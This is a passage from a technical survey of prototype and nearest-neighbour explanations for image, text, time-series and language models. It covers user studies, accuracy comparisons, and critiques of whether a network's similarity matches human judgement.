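Comparing patches lowers accuracy by one or two points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and raises it by one to five points on unusual ones. The largest gain, on images with the "toaster" patch, is the least convincing, because most of it comes from plain kNN and the patch was designed to fool ResNet-50 rather than a classifier that takes a vote among neighbours. On artworks, plain kNN correctly classifies only about three more images in 30,000 than ResNet-50, so the improvement there comes from comparing patches.

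The best patches for classification sometimes differ from those a birdwatcher would choose. When Nguyen and colleagues restricted CHM-Corr to five marked body parts, such as the beak and tail, its accuracy on birds fell by nearly two points. Without this restriction, it can also match patches of background.

### Whether neighbours help people catch mistakes

Nguyen and colleagues then tested these explanations on 709 online participants, 354 of whom saw ImageNet photographs and 355 of whom saw birds. They split each group into six conditions of about 60 people. For each of 30 images, participants saw the classifier's label, its confidence and usually an explanation, and had to accept or reject the label. Half of the images in the pool had wrong labels, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

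| What participants saw | ImageNet | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50's label, no explanation | 81.56% | 65.50% |
| kNN's neighbours | 75.76% | 64.75% |
| EMD-Corr's neighbours with boxes | 78.87% | 67.64% |
| EMD-Corr's neighbours without boxes | 77.72% | 64.12% |
| CHM-Corr's neighbours with boxes | 77.23% | 69.72% |
| CHM-Corr's neighbours without boxes | 77.56% | 65.72% |

On ImageNet, people did best with no explanation. The neighbours may not have harmed their judgement, because each classifier makes different mistakes and ResNet-50's may have been easier to spot. The comparison with and without boxes is fairer, since the classifier stays the same. The boxes made no significant difference on ImageNet, where most people know the objects, but raised accuracy by about four points on birds.

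Plain neighbours made people too trusting. Participants who saw kNN's neighbours rejected only 33% of its wrong bird labels, compared with 41% for those who saw only ResNet-50's labels and 53% for those who saw CHM-Corr's boxes. One would expect this excess trust, because a search for similar pictures finds convincing ones for wrong labels too. The boxes also made people more suspicious of correct labels. CHM-Corr's users accepted 86% of these, compared with 90% for ResNet-50's users.

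In a second analysis, the classifier decided the images on which it was most confident and people judged the rest. Nguyen and colleagues report that such teams can be more accurate than either the classifier or people alone. On ImageNet they were, beating their classifiers by 2.1 points on average, but on birds the average gain was only 0.02 points. The most accurate team on both datasets used ResNet-50 with no explanation, scoring 88.63% on ImageNet and 87.45% on birds. The benefit therefore came from dividing the work by confidence, with no sign that neighbours added to it.

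### Neighbours from several probable classes

If similar pictures make a wrong label convincing, pictures of the alternatives might help. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows the nearest training image from each of the classes that a classifier ranks as most probable. A user who sees a Caspian tern next to an elegant tern can compare the two species, which they couldn't do with five pictures of Caspian terns.

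The same images can also correct the classifier. A second network, the comparator, estimates how likely it is that the input and each neighbour belong to the same class, and the method multiplies this estimate by the classifier's probability for that neighbour's class. If the classifier gives the Caspian tern 0.5 and the elegant tern 0.3, and the comparator gives them 0.2 and 0.9, the products are 0.10 and 0.27, so the prediction changes to the elegant tern.

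With ten probable classes, this method raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 85.83% to 88.59% on birds, from 89.73% to 91.06% on cars and from 85.82% to 86.31% on dogs, but it was about seven times slower. In the same comparison on birds, with the same type of pretrained backbone, plain kNN reached 85.46%, well above ProtoPNet's 81.10% and level with ProtoPool, so learning prototypes improved accuracy little or not at all over keeping every training image.

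The neighbours affect this method's decisions but explain only part of them. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives insight into how the labels are re-ranked, but not into how the black box first predicted them. The comparator is also a deep network, so its estimate of 0.9 needs explaining as much as ProtoPNet's similarity scores do.

Sixty people from the researchers' institution tested the explanations on birds. Thirty-three saw five neighbours from the predicted class, and 27 saw one from each of the five most probable classes. Each judged 30 labels, drawn from a pool in which half were wrong:

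| | Predicted class only | Five probable classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Correct labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |

The overall gain depends on the study's unusually high share of wrong labels. In normal use, this classifier is wrong about 11% of the time. If people accepted and rejected labels at the same rates as in the study, they would be right about 83% of the time with neighbours from the predicted class and 76% with neighbours from five classes. They would do better by accepting every label, which would make them right 88.59% of the time. At those rates, showing neighbours from five classes gives better overall accuracy only when the classifier is wrong on more than about 29% of images. People might behave differently if they met fewer errors. Showing five classes could also be worthwhile with a more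 accurate classifier if missing an error is much worse than checking needlessly, as it may be in medicine.

### Retrieval from frozen foundation models

Large general-purpose backbones have made it easier to classify by neighbours without training anything. Geirhos and colleagues used two of them: DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and CLIP, which learned from images and their captions. Both stay frozen, meaning that nobody adjusts them for the new task. The store contains a vector and a label for each training image, and a neighbour's vote depends on its rank:

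weight = 1 / (2 + rank)

If ranks start at 0, the first three neighbours have weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.25, so the second and third can outvote the first when they agree. On ImageNet, this weighted vote reached 83.6% accuracy with DINOv2, compared with 86.3% for a linear classifier trained on the same features. When Geirhos and colleagues instead gave 50 neighbours and their labels to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that handles both text and images, accuracy rose to 88.5%, compared with 69.6% for Gemini without the neighbours. However, Gemini's answers no longer came from a vote that could be counted.

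The store was as easy to edit as supporters hope. Adding 64 new classes left accuracy on ImageNet almost unchanged, and the classifier identified about 87% of the new images correctly. Reducing the weight of stored images that had often contributed to wrong votes raised ImageNet accuracy from 83.6% to 84.1%. Deleting an image removes its vote, but Geirhos and colleagues note that the image still has an influence if the backbone was trained on it.

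Their results also qualify the earlier finding that nearest-neighbour voting works better on unusual images. With ImageNet photographs in the store, voting reached 62.8% accuracy on artworks and other renditions, compared with 74.4% for the linear classifier. On sketches, voting was ahead, with 61.5% to the classifier's 59.3%. Any advantage seems to depend on the backbone and the type of image.

Later work changes what the store contains or how neighbours vote. *Memory-Modular Classification* (2025) fills the store with images and text from the web, and handles new classes by replacing or extending the contents. *DINO-KNN* (2026) stores labelled patches instead of whole images and uses their votes to label every part of a new image, with no trainable parameters. In *Using Deep Learning Models Pretrained by Self-Supervised Learning for Protein Localization* (2026), a neighbour can vote for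 several labels, because many proteins occur in more than one part of a cell.

Researchers often use such votes to measure the quality of a backbone rather than to explain its decisions, as *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) does. These tests usually weight a neighbour with cosine similarity s in proportion to exp(s / 0.07). A neighbour at 0.9 therefore gets about four times the vote of one at 0.8, which a user would not guess from seeing the two photographs side by side.

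### Objections that also apply to neighbours

Real photographs remove the doubt about whether a decoder has drawn a prototype correctly, but the reason the network matched them remains uncertain. It selects neighbours by latent distance, which may differ from similarity as people see it. A match between whole photographs is also less specific than one between parts. Boxes around patches narrow the match down, but a patch vector can contain information from outside its box, as in ProtoPNet. *DINO-KNN* corrects its features for a positional bias before comparing them, which suggests that two uncorrected patches could match partly because they are in the same place in their photographs.

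The number of neighbours is also a problem. DkNN with 75 neighbours in each of four layers uses 300, and nobody will look at them all. Showing only some of them can hide disagreement. If eight of kNN's 20 neighbours belong to the predicted species and the other 12 are divided among several others, a display of five neighbours from the predicted species shows none of the disagreement, though a confidence of 40% would hint at it.

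Editing the stored examples helps most when a particular photograph causes the error. If the backbone instead places photographs of birds over water close together, deleting one misleading seabird photograph removes only one vote, and another photograph of a bird over water may replace it among the nearest neighbours.

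## Prototypes for text, time series and language models

Two sentences are harder to compare than two bird photographs, because they can resemble each other in subject, wording, tone or grammar. "The soup was cold" and "The soup was superb" share almost every word. "The waiter ignored us" is on a different topic, but it is a complaint, like "The soup was cold". A network that learns to separate good reviews from bad ones will tend to place the two complaints close together, regardless of which sentences a reader would call similar.

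Designers also have to decide what a prototype should be, because a single word often carries too little meaning and a long document contains too many ideas. Elhadri and colleagues quote a general definition that a prototypical part should be reasonably small, sufficiently large and meaningful to people, but they consider it too vague to act on. They suggest borrowing stricter definitions from linguistics, such as one that requires a prototypical sentence to be an affirmative statement with an active verb.

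### Whole sequences as prototypes

Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, introduced ProSeNet, in which each prototype stands for a whole sequence, such as a short review. Its backbone is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps updating a vector that summarises what it has read. ProSeNet compares the final vector with each prototype:

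similarity = exp(−d²)

Here d is the distance between the two vectors, so the similarity is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as d grows. The last layer multiplies the similarities by non-negative weights and sums the products for each class. Projection ties every prototype to a real training sequence, so ProSeNet doesn't need the decoder that Li and colleagues used.

One of the paper's examples is the review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow", which ProSeNet labels negative because of two matches:

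| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for "negative" | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good food but worst service | 0.69 | 2.1 | 1.45 |
| service is really slow | 0.30 | 1.1 | 0.33 |

If no other prototype contributed, the totals would be 1.78 for "negative" and 0 for "positive", and softmax would give "negative" a probability of about 86%. The second prototype contains the actual complaint, but the first scores higher, perhaps because it also praises the food before turning to the service. Ming and colleagues found prototypes that capture such reversals, but a reader can't tell from the similarity score whether the reversal explains the closer match here.

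A training review may contain words that have nothing to do with its label, so ProSeNet also tries to shorten its prototypes. It looks for a subset of the words, in their original order, whose vector lies close to the prototype. A 20-word review has more than a million subsets, so the program removes one word at a time and keeps only the three best candidates at each step. This cut the average prototype for restaurant reviews from 20.1 to 15.1 words without a significant change in accuracy.

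ProSeNet lost little accuracy against an ordinary recurrent network of the same type:

| Task | ProSeNet | Ordinary network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restaurant reviews, positive or negative | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Restaurant reviews, one to five stars | 61.0% | 61.1% |
| Proteins, 100 families | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| Heartbeats, five types | 97.7% | 98.0% |

Users can add, rewrite or delete prototypes in plain text, which is easier than editing a patch of an image. The program then retrains the network with the new list, keeping the text of each prototype fixed but recomputing its vector as the encoder changes. A user who adds "food is good" therefore knows that this phrase will remain a prototype, but not which reviews the retrained network will score as similar to it.

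To test such edits, Ming and colleagues asked online workers which of three prototypes best matched the sentiment of a review. The network's closest prototype was the workers' most popular choice in 61.8% of cases. Ming and colleagues then used the answers to revise 13 prototypes and delete five, and ran the survey again. Agreement rose to 68.2%, while accuracy on the test set barely changed. The gain of 6.4 points is encouraging but small, amounting to at most four or five of the 70 questions in each survey.

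### A review as a series of sentences

Ming and colleagues used only restaurant reviews of fewer than 25 words. A longer review might complain about the wait, praise the food and then criticise the waiter, and few other reviews will do the same. *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020) therefore uses single sentences as prototypes. Its network, ProtoryNet, encodes each sentence of a review separately and finds the most similar prototype. It passes only that similarity to a recurrent network, which processes these similarities in order and predicts the label.

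Hong and colleagues show how ProtoryNet processes this negative restaurant review. The score runs from 0 for negative to 1 for positive:

| Sentence in the review | Closest prototype | Score of the prototype |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I used to LOVE this place | I love this place | 0.972 |
| But the service was TERRIBLE | Food was terrible | 0.011 |
| The woman was so slow and put her FINGER in my food | A complaint that the food finally came but nobody asked for payment | 0.027 |
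| I won't be coming back | I won't be going back | 0.011 |

The last match is nearly word for word, but the third pair shares little more than food and bad service. Some matches seem to miss the writer's point. In another review, "Yes, it's pricey but well worth it" matches a prototype about spending the money somewhere with better service, which has a score of 0.028. Hong and colleagues read this as a drop in an otherwise positive review, although most people would probably take the sentence as praise.

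The scores make a readable graph of how the tone changes, but the network does not use them in its predictions. ProtoryNet calculates them after training by treating each prototype as a complete review. When Hong and colleagues predicted labels from the scores alone, a decision tree reached 92.3% accuracy on Yelp restaurant reviews and a simple average reached 80.2%, compared with 96.2% for ProtoryNet. The recurrent network evidently uses information from the sequence of matches that the scores do not capture, and users cannot see what that information is. With ProtoPNet or ProSeNet, they could at least check the final sum by hand.

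On six sets of reviews, a version of ProtoryNet that also trains the sentence encoder averaged 1.9 points below DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. The gap ranged from 0.5 points on Yelp to 3.1 on reviews of computer games. The paper claims that a version with a frozen encoder, which takes less compute to train, also beats the other interpretable models, but on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes that version reached 77.1%, against 86.9% for ProSeNet.

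Review length explains much of that result, since about two thirds of the Rotten Tomatoes reviews have fewer than 25 words. On short Yelp reviews, ProSeNet reached 94.3% and the frozen ProtoryNet 86.3%. On longer ones, ProtoryNet reached 94.9% and ProSeNet 93.1%. Sentence prototypes thus seem to suit long texts, while short reviews may be better treated as single units.

ProtoryNet also needs very few prototypes. It starts with 200, and Hong and colleagues reduced these to between 7 and 23, depending on the dataset, without losing accuracy. The 15 prototypes for Yelp fit on half a page. However, so short a list has to cover many different sentences. Even before pruning, one prototype matched more than 40% of the sentences in a set of Amazon reviews.

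In a survey of 111 people, participants agreed with ProtoryNet's choice of prototype more often than with ProSeNet's. They also had to find the bad match that led to a wrong prediction. People with technical training did this significantly better with ProtoryNet, but the difference was not significant for the others. Hong and colleagues think ProtoryNet's shorter prototypes made the task easier.

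### Prototypes on top of pretrained language models

Later designs replaced the recurrent network with a pretrained language model, much as image networks start from a backbone trained on ImageNet. *ProtoTEx* (2022) adds prototypes to the encoder of BART-large, which turns a sentence into vectors. The task was to decide whether a sentence contains propaganda, and 35.2% of the sentences did. ProtoTEx used 20 prototypes and, according to the paper, performed about as well as BART-large alone.

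One of the 20 is a "negative" prototype, which gives sentences without propaganda something to match. Sentences with propaganda may share a trick, such as an appeal to fear, but those without it need not have anything else in common. To find out what the prototypes had learned, the researchers assigned each validation sentence to its closest prototype and counted the types of propaganda in each group. They found that the prototypes focused on different types. This shows which sentences tend to be closest to each prototype, though sentences with the same type of propaganda could also share a topic or a source.

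*Proto-lm* (2023) likewise uses a language model to turn text into vectors, which it then compares with prototypes. It reports competitive performance on a range of language tasks. The paper acknowledges that its explanations can be no more interpretable than the underlying language model. It adds that researchers cannot enlarge a text prototype into a heatmap as they do with images, so they interpret it from nearby training examples.

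A small change in wording could change which prototype a text matches, and therefore its label. *Robust Text Classification* (2023) tested prototype-based classifiers against five automated attacks that alter text, using news articles, encyclopedia entries and film reviews. The results varied widely with the model, data and attack. One model scored 47.8% on news articles altered by the BAE attack, while another scored 96.5% on film reviews altered by the TF attack. Showing that prototypes make text classifiers robust therefore requires comparing classifiers with and without prototypes, using the same language model, data and attack. Even if the label is stable, the prototype behind it may not make sense to a reader.

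### Heartbeats, breathing and gestures

Signals such as heart recordings seldom have natural units like sentences, so the researcher must decide where a part begins and ends. In *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes*, Gee, Garcia-Olano and colleagues (2019) used prototypes in three tasks: detecting bradycardia (an abnormally slow heart rate) from preterm infants' heart signals, detecting apnea (pauses in breathing) from their breathing signals, and recognising spoken digits from audio. They changed the training objective to make the prototypes more diverse, and report that the prototypes learned features that help explain the classifications.

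ProSeNet's heartbeat experiment shows more clearly how using prototypes affects accuracy. The data had already been divided into single beats, which gave each prototype a clear medical meaning. After training on 87,000 beats, ProSeNet had 23 useful prototypes, and two independent cardiologists confirmed that they were meaningful. Its overall accuracy was only 0.3 points below the ordinary network's. Averaged over the five types of beat, its precision (the share of its labels that were right) was 85.0%, compared with 90.0% for the ordinary network, and its recall (the share of beats of each type that it found) was 92.6%, compared with 89.3%. On average, it therefore missed fewer beats of a given type but raised more false alarms.

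*ProtoTSNet* (2025) uses fragments of a signal as prototypes and handles several measurements at once. One of its datasets, Libras, records hand movements from 15 classes of gesture. The researchers could draw each prototype as a path on a plane, with the matched fragment in colour, which is far easier to read than two separate curves. They gave each class two prototypes because this made the pictures clearer, although it slightly lowered accuracy. In some classes, both prototypes covered essentially the same fragment of the same recording, similar to the duplicate wing patterns in ProtoPNet.

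### Prototypes inside language models

The text networks above assign labels, but two designs from 2026 build prototypes into language models that generate text. Both models are small. The larger has 1.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on at most 50 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Modern language models may be trained on trillions. The evaluations mostly cover next-token prediction, multiple-choice questions, sentence classification and short continuations, so the models' performance in long conversations and complex programming is largely untested.

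In *Prototype Transformer*, Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) replace attention, the mechanism most language models use to combine information from earlier words. Each layer of their model has 32 prototypes, each of which collects information from earlier words that match it and passes that information to later words that also match. The prototypes are learned vectors that are not tied to particular training examples, so the model does not reason from cases in the way ProtoPNet is supposed to.

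Their largest model has 12 layers and was trained on a dataset of 250 million tokens. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it chooses between, was 29.5, compared with 25.8 for a similar model with ordinary attention. It averaged 67.6% on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and the attention model averaged 71.6%. However, a language model used as a judge preferred the text generated by their model.

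Yordanov and colleagues also used a language model to describe each prototype from the ten sequences that activated it most. By its count, a prototype had an average of 3.86 unrelated themes, compared with 5.02 for an attention head in the ordinary model, so the prototypes were clearer but still mixed several ideas. Disrupting one that seemed to stand for "female" lowered the probability of the word "women" by up to 16.6%, though the average reduction was only 3.13%. Yordanov and colleagues warn against trusting such labels too much.

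Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, keep ordinary attention and put prototypes only at the output. A language model normally turns the text so far into a vector z, then multiplies it by a matrix W to score every possible next token. Their design, PRISM, splits z into prototypes pᵢ and a remainder r:

z = Σᵢ aᵢ pᵢ + r

token scores = Σᵢ aᵢ (W pᵢ) + W r

The number aᵢ measures how closely z points in the direction of prototype i. PRISM sets negative values to zero and keeps only the highest, for example those of 32 prototypes out of 16,384. Users can then see how much each prototype adds to each token's score. In one example, a children's story breaks off after saying that something broken can be fixed with "a little". One prototype supports "bit", another "help", and a third "love" and "care".

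The remainder r has no such explanation. In a PRISM model with 124 million parameters, trained on simple stories, removing r roughly doubled the perplexity. Removing the prototypes worsened predictions far more, so the model relied mostly on them, but an explanation that leaves out r is incomplete. PRISM also skips projection because, Ley and colleagues argue, many different tokens could have followed the same text, which makes a single training token a poor stand-in for a prototype. Instead, training keeps the prototypes close to real token vectors, and users see the passages that activate them most.

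PRISM's accuracy relative to an ordinary model depends on its size and the training data. These comparisons all use 10 billion training tokens:

| Parameters and data | Perplexity, PRISM | Perplexity, ordinary | Average on seven tests, PRISM | Average on seven tests, ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 124 million, FineWeb-Edu | 23.56 | 21.45 | 42.9% | 44.2% |
| 760 million, FineWeb-Edu | 18.38 | 16.18 | 45.2% | 47.4% |
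| 1.6 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 15.96 | 15.24 | 49.0% | 48.9% |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron-CC | 17.90 | 15.50 | 47.3% | 49.7% |

The model in the third row comes from a later run with different prototype settings, so it is not good evidence that the performance gap disappears in larger models. On Nemotron-CC, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to match the average that the ordinary model reached with 10 billion. Some tests also separate the models poorly. Both 1.6-billion-parameter models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored about 52% on WinoGrande, where guessing between the two answers would give 50%.

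Ley and colleagues want to use prototypes to trace an output back to the training text that made it likely. PRISM's rankings of influential passages overlapped substantially with those of EK-FAC, an established approximation, and took about 1/470 of the time. But a passage can resemble the current text without having caused the output. Testing whether it did would require retraining the model without the passage, and Ley and colleagues call further retraining studies an important next step.

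They also used prototypes to reduce sexual content. A keyword search flagged 86 of the 16,384 prototypes, which were then suppressed by subtracting five times their contribution. This went further than switching them off, because it pushed the model away from the tokens they favour. In ratings by another language model, the average for sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the ratings of text quality hardly changed.

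## The objection that the network's similarity is not human similarity

Prototype networks for photographs, sentences and heartbeats all explain a decision by pairing the input with something similar, and users have to work out what the two have in common. Sceptics doubt that users can do this reliably. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argue that a ProtoPNet explanation is understandable only if the network scores two image patches as similar exactly when a person would find them similar. They describe two experiments in which this condition fails.

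### Why the two kinds of similarity would have to agree

"This head looks like that one" is a useful explanation between two people because both find heads similar for much the same reasons, such as the colour or the shape of the beak. If a network matched the heads for some other reason, a user could understand the decision only by interpreting the latent vectors, which come from an uninterpretable backbone. The explanation would still be faithful, because the similarity score determined the decision, but the user would misunderstand what the score measured.

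The network's similarity scores have to agree with human judgments of similarity in both directions. Users can trust the displayed matches if images with a high score always look alike to them. They can also predict how the network will treat a new photograph that looks like an old one if images that look alike always get a high score.

The equivalence is a very strict condition, because a single counterexample breaks it. People sometimes misunderstand each other's comparisons too, and an explanation could still be useful if the network and its users agreed on nearly all the images they were likely to encounter. The condition is also too weak in one respect, because it requires agreement but not shared reasons. Suppose every red bird in a dataset had a short beak. A person who compared colours and a network that compared beaks could agree on every pair until someone added a red bird with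 a long beak.

### A head prototype that matches a stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets with three backbones on CUB. In the first experiment, they took a photograph that the network classified correctly and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. They then searched for small changes to the pixels that would increase this difference:

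average score at the chosen wrong positions − average score at the original positions

If the head prototype scored 1 on the stomach and 5 on the head, the difference would be −4. Noise that changed these scores to 4.5 and 2 would raise the difference to 2.5. The search could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change Hoffmann and colleagues consider imperceptible. In their examples, the head prototype then matched the stomach with a score that was very high for this network, and the network still identified the species correctly. A high score therefore does not guarantee that a person would see a resemblance.

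The paper relies more on examples than on rates, but an appendix reports success rates on 200 correctly classified photographs of 99.5% with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. A photograph counted as a success if the noise moved any one of its five strongest prototypes to another patch, even if that patch was right next to the original, so these rates do not measure how often the matches were absurd.

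### Compression that the explanation does not reveal

In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues used JPEG compression instead of specially crafted noise. They compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species out of 200 at 20% quality, as might happen if the photographs came from different sources. The compression discards detail and leaves faint traces called artefacts. When they showed the network an uncompressed version of a test photograph from one of these species, the score of the prototype that had matched best fell sharply. The compressed and uncompressed versions look nearly the same to a person, so a visible resemblance does not guarantee a high score either.

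The paper gives no rate for these drops, but the accuracy figures suggest that they were common:

| Test photographs | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compressed for the same 100 species as in training | 80.19% | 82.14% | 81.08% |
| None compressed | 44.75% | 46.12% | 49.60% |

Only half of the species differ between the two rows. If accuracy was initially the same for both halves, it fell from about 80% to between 9% and 18% on the affected species.

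The compression artefacts were a confound because they narrowed the possible species from 200 to 100. Any classifier might have learned to use them. But Rudin expected interpretable models to expose such problems, and this one did not. A user would see two similar birds' heads side by side and have no reason to suspect that compression mattered.

Neither experiment asked people to judge similarity. Few people would say that a head looks like a stomach, but someone who looked closely might notice that an image had been compressed to 20% quality.

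### How well the replies work

One defence is that crafted noise and compression mislead neural networks in general, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge. Their own results support this, since noise of the same strength, aimed at the labels instead of the prototypes, reduced the accuracy of both networks they tested to 0%. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) leaves to future research the question of whether prototype networks are more robust than standard black boxes.

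This defence shows that the weakness is not peculiar to prototypes, but it does not make the explanation more reliable. In the stomach examples the label was right, so checking the network's answers would not have revealed the problem. Compression also occurs without an attacker, unlike crafted noise or the substitution of prototypes. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that noise in medical scans could have similar effects, and a strange match would be harder to recognise on a scan than on a bird.

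Training can reduce both problems. Adversarial training, which adds crafted noise to the training images, lowered the success rate of the first experiment to 34.0% with ResNet-18 and 27.0% with ResNet-34. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34, a loss that few users would accept. To address the compression problem, Hoffmann and colleagues gave every training image a 50% chance of compression, which made the scores steadier without fully solving the problem. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs fell by only 1.9 points with ResNet-34 and stayed about the same with the other two networks. *The Co-12 Recipe* recommends training on whatever variations are likely in the intended application, but this only helps with variations that developers foresee.

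### Testing which feature drives a match

The method by Nauta and colleagues for altering an image's hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture addresses the reasons behind a score. Besides explaining single matches, it can summarise what matters to a prototype across all the training images:

importance = Σₖ gₖ × (gₖ − ĝₖ) / Σₖ gₖ

Here gₖ is the prototype's score on image k before the alteration, and ĝₖ is its score afterwards. Suppose changing the hue lowers the score from 5 to 2 on one image and leaves it at 0.5 on another that lacks the feature. The plain average of the two drops is 1.5, but the weighted average is about 2.7, because images that contain the feature count for more. Nauta and colleagues also adjusted the strength of the five alterations so that each moved the latent vectors by the same average distance. Otherwise hue might seem more important than shape just because they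 had changed it more.

Their results show how easily users could misread a prototype. One prototype showed a webbed foot, but its score depended mainly on hue, and the closest matches from other species had red feet. Another showed a red eye, but hue mattered little, and its closest matches had dark and light stripes around the eye. Four prototypes of a white pelican looked much alike to a person, but one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

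Nobody knows in advance which features the network uses, so these importance scores cannot be checked against a correct answer. The alterations also overlap, because smoothing away texture can slightly change a shape. And the method tests only the features on its list. None of the five alterations was designed to detect compression artefacts, so a user would have to suspect them before devising a test for them.

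### Several patches for one prototype

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, try to make the shared feature visible by showing several examples. Their method, ProtoConcepts, turns a prototype from a point into a ball in latent space. The network scores every patch inside the ball as an equally good match, and users see the training patches that fall inside. This makes projection unnecessary. The method then removes any prototype whose ball contains no training patch.

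In one example, a ProtoPNet prototype for the ruby-throated hummingbird shows a red throat, which is how birdwatchers recognise the male. The patches from a ProtoConcepts prototype include both red and grey throats. Ma and colleagues conclude that the ProtoConcepts prototype stands for a broader feature, the grey head and its transition to the body.

Adding ProtoConcepts to ProtoPNet, TesNet or ProtoPool changed accuracy on birds by between −0.9 and +1.2 percentage points. But the starting radius needs tuning. In one ProtoPool model, reducing it from 4.5 to 4.0 cut the number of prototypes with patches to show from 188 to 61 and lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 81.5%. If the radius is too large, the balls may contain patches with little in common.

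Ma and colleagues also asked online workers to use the explanations to identify which of two species the network had predicted. Workers who saw ProtoConcepts explanations were right 62.1% of the time. Those who saw ProtoPNet explanations were right 51.5% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. This suggests that showing several patches makes the evidence easier to read, but the survey used only ten photographs and did not test whether the workers had identified the right feature.

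Extra patches can rule out a feature only if that feature varies between them. If all the patches show the same blue wing with the same stripes, users still cannot tell whether colour or pattern matters. The patches of one prototype may also have no obvious common feature. *Personalized Interpretability* proposes splitting PIP-Net prototypes of this kind into their separate concepts.

### Separating colour from shape and texture

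*LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) separates colour from shape and texture within the network. One branch receives a greyscale photograph and scores shape and texture. The other receives a very small colour version and processes each pixel separately, so it cannot see shapes. The network multiplies the two scores at each position, keeps the highest product for each body part, and averages these products over the parts of a species. If a head scores 0.9 for shape and texture but 0.2 for colour, the product is 0.18, and the user can see that colour caused the poor match.

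To test how much networks rely on colour, Pach and colleagues randomly changed the hues in bird photographs while keeping the brightness the same:

| Network | Original photographs | Altered hues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PIP-Net | 83.9% | 53.0% |
| LucidPPN | 81.9% | 71.7% |
| LucidPPN's greyscale branch alone | 80.3% | 80.3% |

PIP-Net evidently relies heavily on hue, which would surprise users who interpreted its prototypes as shapes. The greyscale branch was, by design, unaffected, because the alteration hardly changes a greyscale image. According to *The Co-12 Recipe*, large changes to hue and other image properties lowered the accuracy of ProtoPNet and ProtoPShare only slightly, so reliance on colour may vary with the design or the kind of alteration.

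LucidPPN was less accurate than PIP-Net on birds (81.5% against 84.3%) and dogs, but more accurate on cars (91.6% against 88.2%) and flowers. In a survey like the one for ProtoConcepts, 30 people who saw LucidPPN's explanations identified the network's decision 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.0% for 30 people who saw PIP-Net's. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.044), and it may have causes other than the separation of colour, since LucidPPN's display labels the body parts on a drawing of a bird. The network learns these parts from masks produced by another model. *OPAL* (2026) suggests that this may partly explain why LucidPPN's prototypes stay on the same part so consistently.

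The separation is incomplete. Shape and texture still share a branch, as Pach and colleagues acknowledge, and a greyscale image retains some information about colour. Their conversion formula turns pure yellow into a brightness of 226 out of 255 and pure red into 76, so the "shape and texture" branch could still distinguish a yellow belly from a red one.

### Learning similarity from people

These repairs help users understand the network's similarity. A more direct approach is to train the network to agree with people. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, collected judgements about which of two images, a or b, looks more like a reference image r. Where people chose a, training minimises

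loss = λ × CrsEnt + (1 − λ) × Σ max(d(r, a) − d(r, b) + 1, 0)

CrsEnt is the usual penalty for wrong labels, and d is the distance in latent space. If a is at a distance of 2 and b at 2.5, the second penalty is 0.5. It falls to zero once a is closer than b by at least 1. The constant λ sets the balance between classifying correctly and agreeing with people, and it was 0.5 in the main experiments.

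Liu and colleagues first tested this on drawings of two fictional insects that differ in the size of their heads and bodies. An ordinary network and the human-aligned one both classified every insect correctly, so alignment did not reduce accuracy. But a simulated person found the aligned network's nearest example more similar than the ordinary network's in 81% to 92% of comparisons, which shows that a network can classify accurately and still disagree with the simulated person about similarity.

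Agreement with the simulated person's judgements of similarity was not always useful. The person identified a species by choosing the more similar of two examples, one from each species. When the person judged similarity only by tail length and texture, which were irrelevant to the species, the answer was right 76% of the time, compared with 75% using the ordinary network's examples. When the person gave all four features equal weight, the figures were 100% and 93%. A network for radiologists should perhaps learn from the judgements of radiologists, not of people who do not know what to look for.

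Untrained people who saw examples chosen by the aligned network diagnosed pneumonia from real chest X-rays with 79.1% accuracy, which Liu and colleagues report as 15.3% higher than with an ordinary network. They warn against using one network to make the decision and another to find convincing pictures for it, because the pictures would persuade people without justifying the decision.

Human judgements can also change large, general-purpose vision models. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), an aligned model's similarities correlated with people's ratings at 0.641, compared with −0.122 for the unaligned model. Neither model was a prototype network. The researchers chose the image pairs on which the two models disagreed most, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

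Kim and Ha (2026), in *Engram Memory Network*, instead measure the resemblance between inputs and prototypes with LPIPS and DISTS, two automatic measures meant to approximate human perception. Their network improved on an earlier design by 17.06% on average. However, both measures are themselves based on a neural network's features, so a good result shows agreement with another network's measure of similarity. Kim and Ha also report that settings which raised accuracy made the explanations moderately worse.

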